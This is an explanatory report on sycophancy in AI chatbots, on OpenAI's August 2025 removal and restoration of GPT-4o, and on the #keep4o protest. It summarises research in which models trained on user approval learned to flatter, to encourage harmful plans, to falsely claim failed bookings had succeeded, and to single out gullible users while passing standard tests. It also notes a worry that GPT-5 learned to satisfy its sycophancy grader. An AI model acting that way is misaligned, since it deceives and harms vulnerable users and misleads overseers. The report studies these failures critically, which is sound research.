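Well before HH, researchers had suspected that ratings favor sycophancy. The best-known early evidence is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023). According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), that paper showed that sycophancy was widespread in commercial assistants. It also found that both people and preference models, which developers train to predict people's choices, often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer.

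More recent experiments involve the kind of personal conversation that matters for Replika and GPT-4o. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models on requests for advice and similar statements. The models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

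They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a sycophantic version of GPT-4o and the rest got a critical one.

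People rated the sycophantic answers roughly 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic version trusted it more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They were also 25 percent more convinced that they had been right and 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

A developer who trained on these ratings would have rewarded the version that left people less inclined to make up with each other. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so people who give flattery a thumbs-up may sincerely believe they are rating impartial advice.

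A serious limitation of the experiment is that it compares agreement with disapproval. In the earlier preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the instructions behind the two live chatbots. The sycophantic one had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would enjoy eight rounds with the second chatbot, and few developers would want to release it. The gap might be much smaller if the second chatbot were tactful and agreed with some of what the user said. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, having found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

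The effect on ratings is also modest, about half a point on a seven-point scale in the live chats. But a small preference is enough for training if it is consistent.

### What happens when approval is the only goal?

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model to maximize thumbs-ups and nothing else, which is equivalent to setting w to 1 in the invented example.

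The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. In each cycle, the chatbot held many short conversations with other AI models, which played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers then trained the chatbot on conversations with especially good or bad ratings and repeated the cycle with the updated chatbot.

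There were four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-like chats, users wanted to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs, and liked being encouraged. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
- In advice chats, users were unsure about trying something harmful, and those who tried it had a good time at first and rated later answers more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
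- In political chats, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

These behaviors appeared within a few cycles. The researchers had designed the simulated users to reward such answers, which makes the result less surprising, but it still shows that safety training provided little protection once the rewards conflicted with it.

The results were more worrying when only some users rewarded bad answers. In the therapy-like chats, the researchers divided the users into two groups. One group's background information suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rated harmful encouragement highly. The others were independent-minded and did not. Even when the first group made up just 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everybody else appropriate advice. Nobody had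 instructed it to treat the two groups differently, but doing so earned the highest score from both.

A company would find this very hard to detect from its averages. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on a model that had learned to target the 2 percent, it scored the same as before training. The remedies they tried had limited success. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when it made up as much as 75 percent of the training data, although it improved scores on the standard tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking chats the chatbot switched from lying about bookings to discouraging people from making them, which is harder to catch.

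The experiment is limited evidence about ChatGPT, because OpenAI trains on many signals at once and real people are not simulated users with a fixed weakness. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setup in particular was unrealistic. They argue that the mechanism needs only a few people who reward harmful answers, and it seems likely that some exist. The experiment is best understood as a warning that average ratings can hide harmful answers given to a small group of users. Two percent of ChatGPT's weekly audience in April 2025 would have been 10 million people, but nobody knows the true share.

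### Are ratings really where sycophancy comes from?

Two papers from late 2026 challenge most researchers' view that sycophancy comes from preference training, the stage at which developers train a model on people's choices between answers. Yang and colleagues tested this view on three families of small models (OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3) whose developers had published a saved copy from every training stage. They used three sycophancy tests, making nine comparisons.

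Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it the same or lowered it in the other five.

The test most relevant to this report measures social sycophancy, such as validating users and accepting their framing of a problem. The models scored between 41 and 53 percent when they had only learned from text, and between 75 and 84 percent after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then changed their scores by at most four points, in either direction. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may deserve more blame than users' preferences do.

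*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 saved copies from five families of models. Models trained only to continue text rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, while every model with further training sometimes did. Yang and colleagues found nearly the opposite for models trained only to continue text, which gave up correct answers under pressure 59 to 78 percent of the time. These models are awkward to test because they don't hold conversations, and differences in method may explain the conflict. Both papers support the conclusion that models can be sycophantic before they are trained on preferences.

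This weakens any claim that user approval is the sole source of sycophancy, but it does not rule out thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a cause of GPT-4o's. The models in these studies are small, and their preference training typically uses prepared pairs of better and worse answers rather than clicks from a product's own users. Yang and colleagues were also asking where sycophancy first appears, while OpenAI was explaining why a finished model suddenly became worse. Example answers could create most ordinary sycophancy, and user ratings could still add a great deal more.

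User preferences could also enter early, during supervised fine-tuning. Developers often take the example answers for this stage from existing models. If people's ratings shaped those models, some of the raters' taste for flattery could pass into the new one. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require tracing where the examples came from.

Users do not choose the weights or the training data. Even if their ratings caused all of the April problem, OpenAI decided how much those ratings should count.

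### From flattery to attachment

None of these experiments trained a chatbot on approval and then tested whether people became attached to it. The evidence for a link is therefore indirect, and some parts of it are much stronger than others.

It is fairly well established that people tend to rate agreement above criticism. Good evidence also shows that agreement makes them trust a chatbot more and say they will come back, at least after one conversation. The evidence that this leads to a lasting bond is weaker. Cheng and colleagues asked people about their intentions but did not track what they did later. Williams and colleagues used conversations of only one or two exchanges because their training became unstable with longer ones. Neither setup allowed for the shared history that attachment can grow from.

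A company can still select for attachment without training for it directly. During training, ratings change what a model is likely to say. A/B tests come later and help the company choose among finished versions. If the company prefers the version that brings people back every day, and people come back partly because they feel close to it, then versions that foster closeness have an advantage, even if nobody intends this. According to the employees, HH won such a test.

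OpenAI had some warning from its experience with Replika. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Replika was using OpenAI's technology in 2020, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers examined the app as it boomed during the pandemic. When Replika started charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to cope with depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings. OpenAI's staff argued about whether this kind of companionship was an acceptable use of their technology and whether adults should be free to choose it, and the two companies eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI at the time, said that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

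### Can a chatbot be warm without being sycophantic?

A company can keep what people loved about GPT-4o and remove the flattery only if the two are separable. The most direct evidence on this is discouraging and comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's answers in a warmer style, with strict instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers. They used no user ratings. They compared the warm models with the originals on questions with clear right answers, covering general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

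The warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness along with their question, and to 11 points when they stated a false belief. In one example, a user says they are feeling down and that they think the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

To check whether any retraining on new answers would have made the models worse, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of them on cold versions of the same conversations, with short, direct and emotionally neutral answers. These models did about as well as the originals, or better. The warm models also did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and math, except for the smallest, which scored lower on the knowledge test. Warmth training therefore left most of their abilities intact but changed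 what they did in conversation.

Trying to make a chatbot kinder could also make it sycophantic, so that it agrees with people when it shouldn't, even if the developer ignores user ratings. OpenAI's first report said the April update was meant to improve GPT-4o's default personality.

But this result concerns models retrained to be warm. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that developers could reward warmth and accuracy together, or train on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists. They say it is an open question whether that would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

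One experiment by Cheng and colleagues, with 804 participants, varied warmth and sycophancy independently. Some people read a friendly reply saying that they were in the wrong, and others a machine-like reply saying that they were in the right. It is somewhat encouraging that GPT-4o, when told to, could write a warm reply that disagreed with the user. Agreement raised people's ratings of the answer, but a friendly tone did not significantly change those ratings, how people judged their own behavior or how willing they were to come back. The tone's only clear effect was a modest one on how moral they thought the chatbot was.

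If that holds more generally, removing warmth would be a poor way to reduce sycophancy, since a cold chatbot can flatter people just as effectively. A friendly tone also might not be enough to make users accept candor. However, these participants read one short reply about somebody else's dispute, and warmth may matter much more when someone has confided in a chatbot for a year.

The way sycophancy is measured is also part of the difficulty. The social sycophancy test that Yang and colleagues used counts emotional validation as one sign of sycophancy. The warm and candid answer to the novelist could therefore lose points for first recognizing how much the book means to her, even though it goes on to warn her about the money. A developer who trained against such a score might well produce a colder model and conclude that warmth and honesty are incompatible.

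Suppose the invented example also includes that kind, candid answer, which scores 0.8 on the main signal, like the other candid answer, and 0.7 on thumbs data because of its kindness. Its total is 0.8 − 0.1w, so the flattering answer overtakes it only when w exceeds 0.5. Teaching a model to disagree kindly would therefore let a developer give thumbs data much more weight before the flattering answer scored higher. But as long as some people still prefer flattery, a high enough weight would still favor it.

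Current evidence suggests that a single answer can be warm without being sycophantic, but that training a model for warmth in the ordinary way tends to make it more sycophantic too. Keeping the two separate across millions of conversations would probably take deliberate training, which none of these studies tried. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, and many users found it colder, but this doesn't show that reducing sycophancy required making the model colder.

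## Why did OpenAI remove GPT-4o in August 2025 and bring it back within days?

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI began moving everyone from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which flattered people much less in OpenAI's own tests. About a day later, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back. It is partly true that OpenAI made ChatGPT safer and then gave in to its users, but OpenAI gave a reason other than safety for removing GPT-4o, and much of the anger that week had nothing to do with attachment.

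### The launch and the eulogy

OpenAI presented GPT-5 in a livestream that started at 17:00 UTC, according to *Release of GPT-5* (2025), a thread on the company's forum. GPT-5 combined a fast model that answered most questions, a slower reasoning model for the hard ones, and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the router considers the type and complexity of the conversation, whether the task needs tools, and requests such as "think hard about this". It also keeps learning from users, including when they switch models and which responses they prefer. User approval therefore influenced which model answered, as well as how OpenAI trained the models.

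During the GPT-5 launch stream, a presenter announced that OpenAI would be "deprecating all of our previous models", or withdrawing them, and wanted to give them "a proper goodbye". The presenter had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-4o, one of the models being withdrawn, for a heartfelt eulogy to the earlier ChatGPT models. According to a transcript of The Sun's video of the stream, *OpenAI launches HIGHLY anticipated GPT-5 model as AI race ramps up* (2025), the presenter found a line of GPT-4o's eulogy "rather generic", preferred GPT-5's, and compared talking to the new model to chatting with a "high IQ and EQ friend".

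The joke relied on the audience being glad to be rid of the old models. According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, Altman later admitted to reporters that OpenAI had expected just about everyone to be happy with an upgrade and had not considered the bond some users had formed with GPT-4o.

A recent event had suggested that people might take the removal of GPT-4o badly. On 2 August, about 200 people held a funeral in a San Francisco warehouse for Claude 3, a family of models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* admits that many of the mourners were easy to dismiss as local eccentrics. Anthropic had at least given two months' notice before shutting off access.

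OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users no transition period, though it had given notice in the past. An entry of 10 April 2025 in its *ChatGPT Release Notes* gave users 20 days' warning that GPT-4, the model before GPT-4o, would leave ChatGPT. On 7 August, the day it removed GPT-4o, OpenAI gave users of an older voice mode 30 days' notice. Users of the other models removed that day also got no transition period. In *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess*, Edwards (2025) put the number of these models at about nine, depending on how one counts them.

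### The promise of 8 August

The next day, Altman and his colleagues answered questions on Reddit. Altman wrote that GPT-5 was better at writing than earlier models and asked whether users agreed. Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down* reports that several disagreed, calling the new model "sterile" and "much worse" and complaining that it answered "briefly and dryly".

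At about 11:54 a.m. in California, roughly 26 hours after the livestream began, Altman replied, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and said that OpenAI would bring the model back for subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan. The time comes from a timestamp in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025).

Altman also posted a list of changes on X, which Willison (2025) copied in full. ChatGPT Plus users could choose to keep using GPT-4o, and OpenAI would double their usage limits for GPT-5. The company would show more clearly which model was answering and make it easier to select the reasoning model manually. It had no fixed plan for how long it would keep GPT-4o available. On Reddit, he said OpenAI was still "trying to gather more data on the tradeoffs", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*.

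Luka took about seven weeks to reverse its decision on Replika. One reason OpenAI could act much faster is that it had kept GPT-4o running for developers through the API, so restoring it probably required little more than adding it back to ChatGPT's model menu.

### One day, three days or five?

Press accounts date the reversal to anywhere between 8 and 13 August, because GPT-4o came back in steps and different writers picked different ones.

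| Date | Step | Who could use GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI starts rolling out GPT-5 | Only people whose accounts did not have GPT-5 yet |
| 8 August | Altman promises to restore GPT-4o | Plus subscribers, once the change reached them |
| About 9 August | GPT-4o returns behind a setting | Subscribers who switched the setting on |
| 12 August | GPT-4o returns to the standard menu | All paying users |

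In the second step, subscribers had to find the "Show legacy models" option in their settings, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* dates this step to 9 August and includes Team, a plan for small businesses, as well as Plus. Platformer dates Altman's statement that GPT-4o would return to Sunday 10 August, but he had already said so on Friday. Platformer may have merged the promise with his weekend posts about usage limits.

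SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) dates the return to Tuesday 12 August. Neowin's *ChatGPT brings back GPT-4o, boosts limits after GPT-5 rollout backlash* is clearer than most because it separates the previous week's legacy list from Tuesday's return to the main menu. The copy of Tuesday's post in Engadget's *You can pick ChatGPT's older AI models again* (2025) is dated 13 August, presumably because of time zones.

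OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back about a day after removing it, made it available to some subscribers after about two days, and gave it to all paying users after five.

Altman's wording on 12 August caused further confusion. He wrote that GPT-4o was back in the menu "for all paid users by default", and a VentureBeat headline called it "a default". He meant that subscribers would see GPT-4o in the menu without changing a setting. GPT-5 was still the default model, used unless someone chose another. Free users did not get GPT-4o back.

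OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users, whereas Luka had decided who could have the old Replika back by when they had joined. Someone who had confided in GPT-4o for a year on a free account had to subscribe to get it back, while a new subscriber who had never used it could start immediately. Luka's rule would have suited OpenAI better if its main aim had been to spare people a loss. But OpenAI never claimed to have designed the restoration around attachment, and companies most want to keep their paying customers.

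### What else were people angry about?

The part of GPT-5's router that decides when to use the reasoning model, called the autoswitcher, was broken for "a chunk of the day" on 7 August, the day GPT-5 launched. Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some of the people who said that day that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o were therefore judging a malfunctioning GPT-5. According to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*, Altman also conceded that the launch had been bumpier than the company hoped.

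Many users disliked having a router at all, so repairing it would not have satisfied everyone. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) found that users resented the loss of control, and that some suspected OpenAI of trying to deceive them. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies such systems, told Goldman he believed, but couldn't confirm, that the router sometimes sent parts of one question to different models and combined answers that didn't quite agree. William Falcon, who runs an AI company, thought the real problem was that GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4.

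Platformer described both professional and personal losses. People who had built GPT-4o or another model into their work found their routines broken, or felt that ChatGPT was now sending every question to a cheaper and weaker model. Others felt a personal loss. One user said in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". Fortune (2025) quotes another who had "lost my only friend overnight with no warning".

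Many complaints don't fit neatly under either heading. Willison quoted a commenter who granted that GPT-5 might be stronger at coding but relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay", and who said losing it hurt their ability "to work and create". A novelist who misses GPT-4o's prose might write almost the same post as a lonely person who misses its company.

OpenAI's remedies give some idea of which complaints led it to restore GPT-4o. It responded to complaints about the router by repairing it, adding visible labels and letting users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". It responded to complaints about message limits by raising them, eventually to 3,000 messages a week with the reasoning model. It could have done all of this without bringing GPT-4o back. OpenAI restored the model because people wanted it in particular, whether for company, for writing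 or for a familiar way of working.

Altman's explanation was just as broad. In a post quoted by Engadget, he admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about what they liked in GPT-4o, though he still considered GPT-5 better in most respects. Over the weekend he remarked on how strongly people were attached to particular models. But when he called the sudden removal a mistake, he referred to models that users "depended on in their workflows".

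Users also objected to the lack of notice, and OpenAI made promises about that too. Its later handling of the old voice mode suggests that notice alone would not have ended the complaints. OpenAI gave users of that mode 30 days' notice, but on 9 September it kept the mode because it had heard that it was "special to some folks".

### Did people cancel their subscriptions?

Some users probably cancelled their subscriptions, but no figures seem to have been published. The evidence consists of posts by people announcing that they were leaving. One Reddit user, whose post received 10,000 upvotes, wrote "I'm done", which may or may not mean that they stopped paying.

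OpenAI's figures suggest the opposite but don't settle the question. *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* (Heath, 2025) reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said usage had risen since the launch. But with 700 million weekly users, total usage could easily rise even if several thousand subscribers left. Altman said that API revenue had roughly doubled in 48 hours, but that revenue comes from developers, who had never lost GPT-4o, so it isn't evidence of what the protesters did.

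Altman made his promise after 26 hours, so a long decline in subscriptions is unlikely to have caused the reversal. OpenAI could have seen a sudden jump in cancellations by then, or feared one. It could also have concluded from the Reddit session that it had made an avoidable mistake that was easy to correct. Daily cancellation figures for that week would help distinguish between these explanations.

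### The reason OpenAI gave

OpenAI said it removed the old models to make ChatGPT simpler. Before the launch, Altman told journalists that the menu of models was a "very confusing mess". Turley made the same point to Heath after the reversal, arguing that the average user doesn't spend time on Reddit and finds it overwhelming to work out which model suits which question. He said the vast majority of users had only ever used the default.

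This is believable, since Willison, who had no reason to help OpenAI, also thought the menu was terrible. He added that it had left many people using GPT-4o, by then over a year old, so they never saw what newer models could do.

Simplicity explains why OpenAI took the old models off the main menu, but not why it removed them completely. It could have hidden GPT-4o behind a setting that the average user would never have come across, as it did within about two days. Turley more or less conceded this when he said that not continuing to offer GPT-4o, "at least in the interim, was a miss". By 12 August, paying users had the three GPT-5 modes, GPT-4o, and a switch that revealed several more models, so the simpler menu had lasted less than a week for them.

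An alternative explanation is that OpenAI wanted to save money, though Turley said "It definitely wasn't a cost thing". Running many models at once takes up expensive chips (GPUs), and a router can send easy questions to a cheap model. Platformer's writer, who disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, assumed that platforms push people toward the cheapest option when they can. Turley's denial may well be true of GPT-4o, but cost clearly affected which of the other models came back. Altman limited GPT-4.5 to the $200-a-month Pro plan, saying it "costs a lot of GPUs".

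### Did OpenAI undo a safety measure?

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published on launch day, provides the best evidence that removing GPT-4o made ChatGPT safer. OpenAI tested for sycophancy in two ways.

In the offline test, OpenAI gave each model a fixed set of realistic messages that could provoke a sycophantic answer. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, with lower scores being better. OpenAI's launch post describes this as a fall in sycophantic replies from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent. Because the messages were chosen to provoke flattery, GPT-4o's everyday rate was presumably lower than 14.5 percent.

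For the live test, OpenAI took a random sample of answers from early A/B tests with real users. Sycophancy was 69 percent less common with GPT-5's fast model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 percent less common among paying users. OpenAI called these results preliminary and gave only the relative change, so the 75 percent drop could mean a fall from 20 percent of answers to 5 percent, or from 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

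Both tests used the most recent GPT-4o as the baseline. People often confuse the model that returned in August with the notoriously flattering April update, which OpenAI had rolled back in the spring. Nothing Altman wrote in August suggested that he was restoring a different GPT-4o from the one people had been using until the launch. The 0.145 score therefore roughly describes the model subscribers got back, which still did nearly three times as badly as its replacement even after the April update had been removed.

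The improvement calls for some caution because OpenAI graded answers for sycophancy while training GPT-5 and used the grade as a reward signal. If the tests used a similar grader, GPT-5 may partly have learned to satisfy the grader. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, raises a related worry that training against obvious flattery will eventually produce flattery that people don't notice. It still counts the immediate change as a large improvement, which seems right. The live figures also deserve some weight because they come from real conversations.

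When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, it had published numbers showing that the model was more sycophantic than GPT-5, but none showing that it made people more emotionally dependent. Shortly before GPT-5 launched, OpenAI had conceded in a post that Willison quoted that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". But in the GPT-5 system card, it said that emotional dependency was hard to measure and seemed to be rare, and that it was still developing reliable tests. OpenAI credited GPT-5 with progress on unhealthy emotional reliance only later in August, when GPT-4o was already back.

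Safety doesn't appear to have been an unstated reason for the removal. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o along with several other models, kept selling it to developers, and within about a day promised to bring it back for subscribers. Altman's posts announcing the return mentioned no new safeguards. OpenAI probably wouldn't have acted this way if it had considered the model too harmful to offer. In September it announced a safeguard that would reroute sensitive conversations, but GPT-4o had been back for more than three weeks by then.

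OpenAI probably didn't remove GPT-4o as a safety measure, which Luka at least claimed its filter was. The removal still had a safety benefit, according to OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI gave up that benefit for every subscriber who went back to GPT-4o, while free users kept it. GPT-5 had reduced sycophancy most among paying users.

In its GPT-5 launch post, OpenAI acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can sometimes lower user satisfaction, but it said the model's other improvements meant people would continue to have good conversations. This may have been true for most people, but OpenAI had not planned for the others.

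OpenAI had planned for people who wanted a different tone. GPT-5 launched with four optional personalities, including Listener, which was supposed to be "warm and laid-back". OpenAI said that all four met its internal standard on sycophancy. A kinder voice without the flattery was in principle the compromise that attached users needed, but they had to find it in their settings, and it was a new character when they were asking for an old one.

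### The warmer GPT-5 of 15 August

OpenAI's last concession that week was to make GPT-5 warmer, which affected far more people than GPT-4o's return. On 12 August Altman promised a new personality that would be "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". On 15 August OpenAI changed the default personality for everyone, including free users, saying people had found the original "too reserved and professional".

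The change was small. GPT-5 would now make remarks such as "Good question" or "Great start", or briefly acknowledge the user's circumstances. OpenAI said this differed from sycophancy, which it defined as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere", and that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy over the previous personality. It added that making models warm without making them sycophantic was an unsolved research problem.

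The August definition is narrower than the one OpenAI used in May, which covered much more than flattery. The dangerous answer to the novelist with two months of savings might fall outside the August definition, because it need not feel insincere. And "Great start" may be a compliment the user hasn't earned. OpenAI said the tests were the ones in the system card. If so, they may have covered more than the definition did, but this time the company published no scores.

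OpenAI also didn't explain how it had made GPT-5 warmer. Its claim is easier to believe if it only edited the system prompt, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructing a model to be warm did less damage than retraining it.

A later OpenAI document shows that the August version of GPT-5 that did so poorly on the company's emotional reliance test was the 15 August version, which OpenAI had made warmer. Without scores for the colder GPT-5 of 7 August and for GPT-4o, it is impossible to tell whether the added warmth made the result worse, or whether subscribers who went back to GPT-4o were worse off in this respect than other users.

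## Who protested, what did they ask for, and how many users did they represent?

OpenAI later wrote that it brought GPT-4o back after hearing from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", but it didn't give the size of the subset. Four studies have since analyzed posts about the change. They show a fair amount about what protesters wanted, but much less about how many other users agreed.

### The first week

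Lai collected the English-language posts on X (formerly Twitter) with the #keep4o hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. There were 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and marked what kind of dependence on GPT-4o it expressed, if any.

About 27 percent of the posts expressed relational attachment, treating GPT-4o as a friend, partner or source of comfort. About 13 percent expressed instrumental dependency, describing GPT-4o as part of how the writer worked. About 6 percent expressed both, and more than half were coded as neither.

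The 13 percent probably overstates how many posts were about work. One of Lai's codes under this heading, "personal relevance", covers feeling respected, validated and understood, which isn't obviously about work. That code applied to 143 posts, and the productivity code applied to 55. Attachment therefore outweighed practical dependence by at least two to one in these posts, and probably by more.

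These are shares of posts, and the shares of people could be quite different. Ten accounts wrote 28 percent of the posts, and the most active one wrote 79 posts, while more than half of the accounts posted only once. Many posters wrote directly to the company. Of 598 replies, 231 went to Altman and 60 to OpenAI.

Lai may also have missed some of the attachment by focusing on English. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, over 90 percent of them from X. Attachment appeared in 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones. English speakers were more likely to joke, insult someone or criticize how OpenAI runs its platform.

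Naito attributes the difference to culture, arguing that people in Japan tend to define themselves more through their relationships, but the posts can't be used to test this. Japanese users may already have been more likely to treat GPT-4o as a companion, or they may use X differently. Naito also put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, and posts with an ambiguous emotional tone were more common in Japanese, so this rule may have widened the gap. The difference is large enough that it is probably real, but 150 posts from two days are too few to measure it precisely.

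### Grief and rights

Many protesters also argued that OpenAI had wronged them by taking away a choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and called this a basic right. Replika's users had made a similar argument in 2023. Lai cites work by Ciriello and colleagues, who found that these users were both grieving a companion and disputing how much control the company should have.

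Lai tested whether complaints about lost choice went together with talk of rights. A program searched the posts for phrases such as "no option" and "forced", and separately for words such as "consent" and "democracy".

Rights language appeared in 27.7 percent of the posts that mentioned lost choice and in 14.9 percent of the others, making it 1.85 times as common in the first group. The 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio runs from 1.28 to 2.68, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the size of the difference is uncertain. Lai found no clear link between lost choice and the language of grief.

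In the study, rights language was most common in posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed". It appeared in 16 of those 31 posts, or 51.6 percent. With a sample that small, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 35 to 68 percent, and even that range assumes the posts are independent, when one person may have written several. Lai calls the result suggestive.

The main result also depends heavily on those 31 posts. Rights language appeared in 14.6 percent of the 41 posts that described lost choice in plainer words, such as "no option", which is almost exactly the rate in the rest of the sample. The two word lists may also overlap slightly. Lai meant to keep them separate, but "removed without consent" is an example of coercive wording and "consent" is an example of rights language.

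The keyword search also found only about a tenth of the posts that human readers judged to be about lost choice. Lai's accuracy figures imply that the readers saw some loss of choice in roughly 45 percent of all posts, including indirect complaints, such as complaints that the model had changed without warning. By that estimate, lost choice was a more common theme than attachment.

Lai argues that the forced switch turned private grievances into a collective protest. This is plausible, and the human readings support it better than the keyword test does. But the study has no comparison case in which OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and kept GPT-4o available, so it can't show how much less people would have protested.

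### Eight months of Keep4o

Wu's dataset contains 61,846 posts in 38 languages, made between August 2025 and March 2026 by 6,270 accounts, or about ten posts per account. Posting spiked in August, rose again around later changes to the model, and was highest around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026.

OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice of that retirement, which was not enough on its own to keep the protest small. But the campaign had already been organizing for six months, and the number of posts is a poor measure of how many people protested.

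Wu excluded posts that were too fragmentary to interpret, which left 57,419. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, then sorted these by the reasons and demands they contained. About 40 percent included a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. One post could count under two reasons, so the shares for each reason add up to more than 100 percent.

| Reason | Share of the 22,879 posts that gave one |
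|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| GPT-4o's style and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalized help and a history of working together | 11% |

The top five are close enough that a modest number of sorting errors could change their order. They also overlap. Of the posts that mentioned personalized help or a shared working history, 63 percent also mentioned trust or the relationship. For example, one supporter quoted on Change.org's topic page *4o* calls GPT-4o both her professional writing partner and a treasured family member named Cleo. She has a spinal cord injury and had feared that her cognitive abilities were deteriorating.

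Just under half the posts made a specific demand, and these could count under up to three headings.

| Demand | Share of the 27,560 posts that made one |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46% |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop or reverse changes to how the model behaves | 21% |
| Give users control over which model they use | 20% |
| Stop stigmatizing people who use GPT-4o | 13% |
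| Respect the rights and welfare of users or AI | 12% |
| Make transitions fairer, with notice and adequate replacements | 12% |
| Preserve old models or let people run them independently | 4% |
| Compensate users or otherwise make up for their losses | 1% |

Wu emphasizes that 5,132 posts asked only for access to GPT-4o, while 15,947 made only other demands. Wu concludes that the campaign was about how companies manage their models as well as about keeping GPT-4o. That seems partly right, but the counting rules exaggerate the evidence for it, because a hashtag alone could not count as a demand. A post that said "OpenAI owes us an answer" and added #keep4o would therefore count as demanding only an answer, although the hashtag is itself a call to keep the model.

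The demand to stop changing the model's behavior is the most relevant to safety. Wu's category for it includes objections to the router that moved sensitive conversations to other models, to safety mechanisms, and to other restrictions. One Change.org petition, *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, called for "no forced routing" and "no hidden switches". Some protesters were therefore opposing a safeguard, at least in effect, but Wu's category is too broad to show how many objected to the safeguard itself and how many objected to being given a model they hadn't asked for.

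GPT-4o users complained about stigma partly because people had called them addicted or delusional. In November 2025, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" added to the bad feeling by calling GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and writing "I hope it dies soon". He later deleted the post.

All of these shares are provisional. Wu, an independent researcher, describes the reliability checks as preliminary. Five AI models and one human agreed moderately well on the reasons in a sample of 200 posts, but nobody has yet checked the sorting of demands this way. A search for one campaign's hashtag also mostly finds its supporters, and careful sorting can't correct for that.

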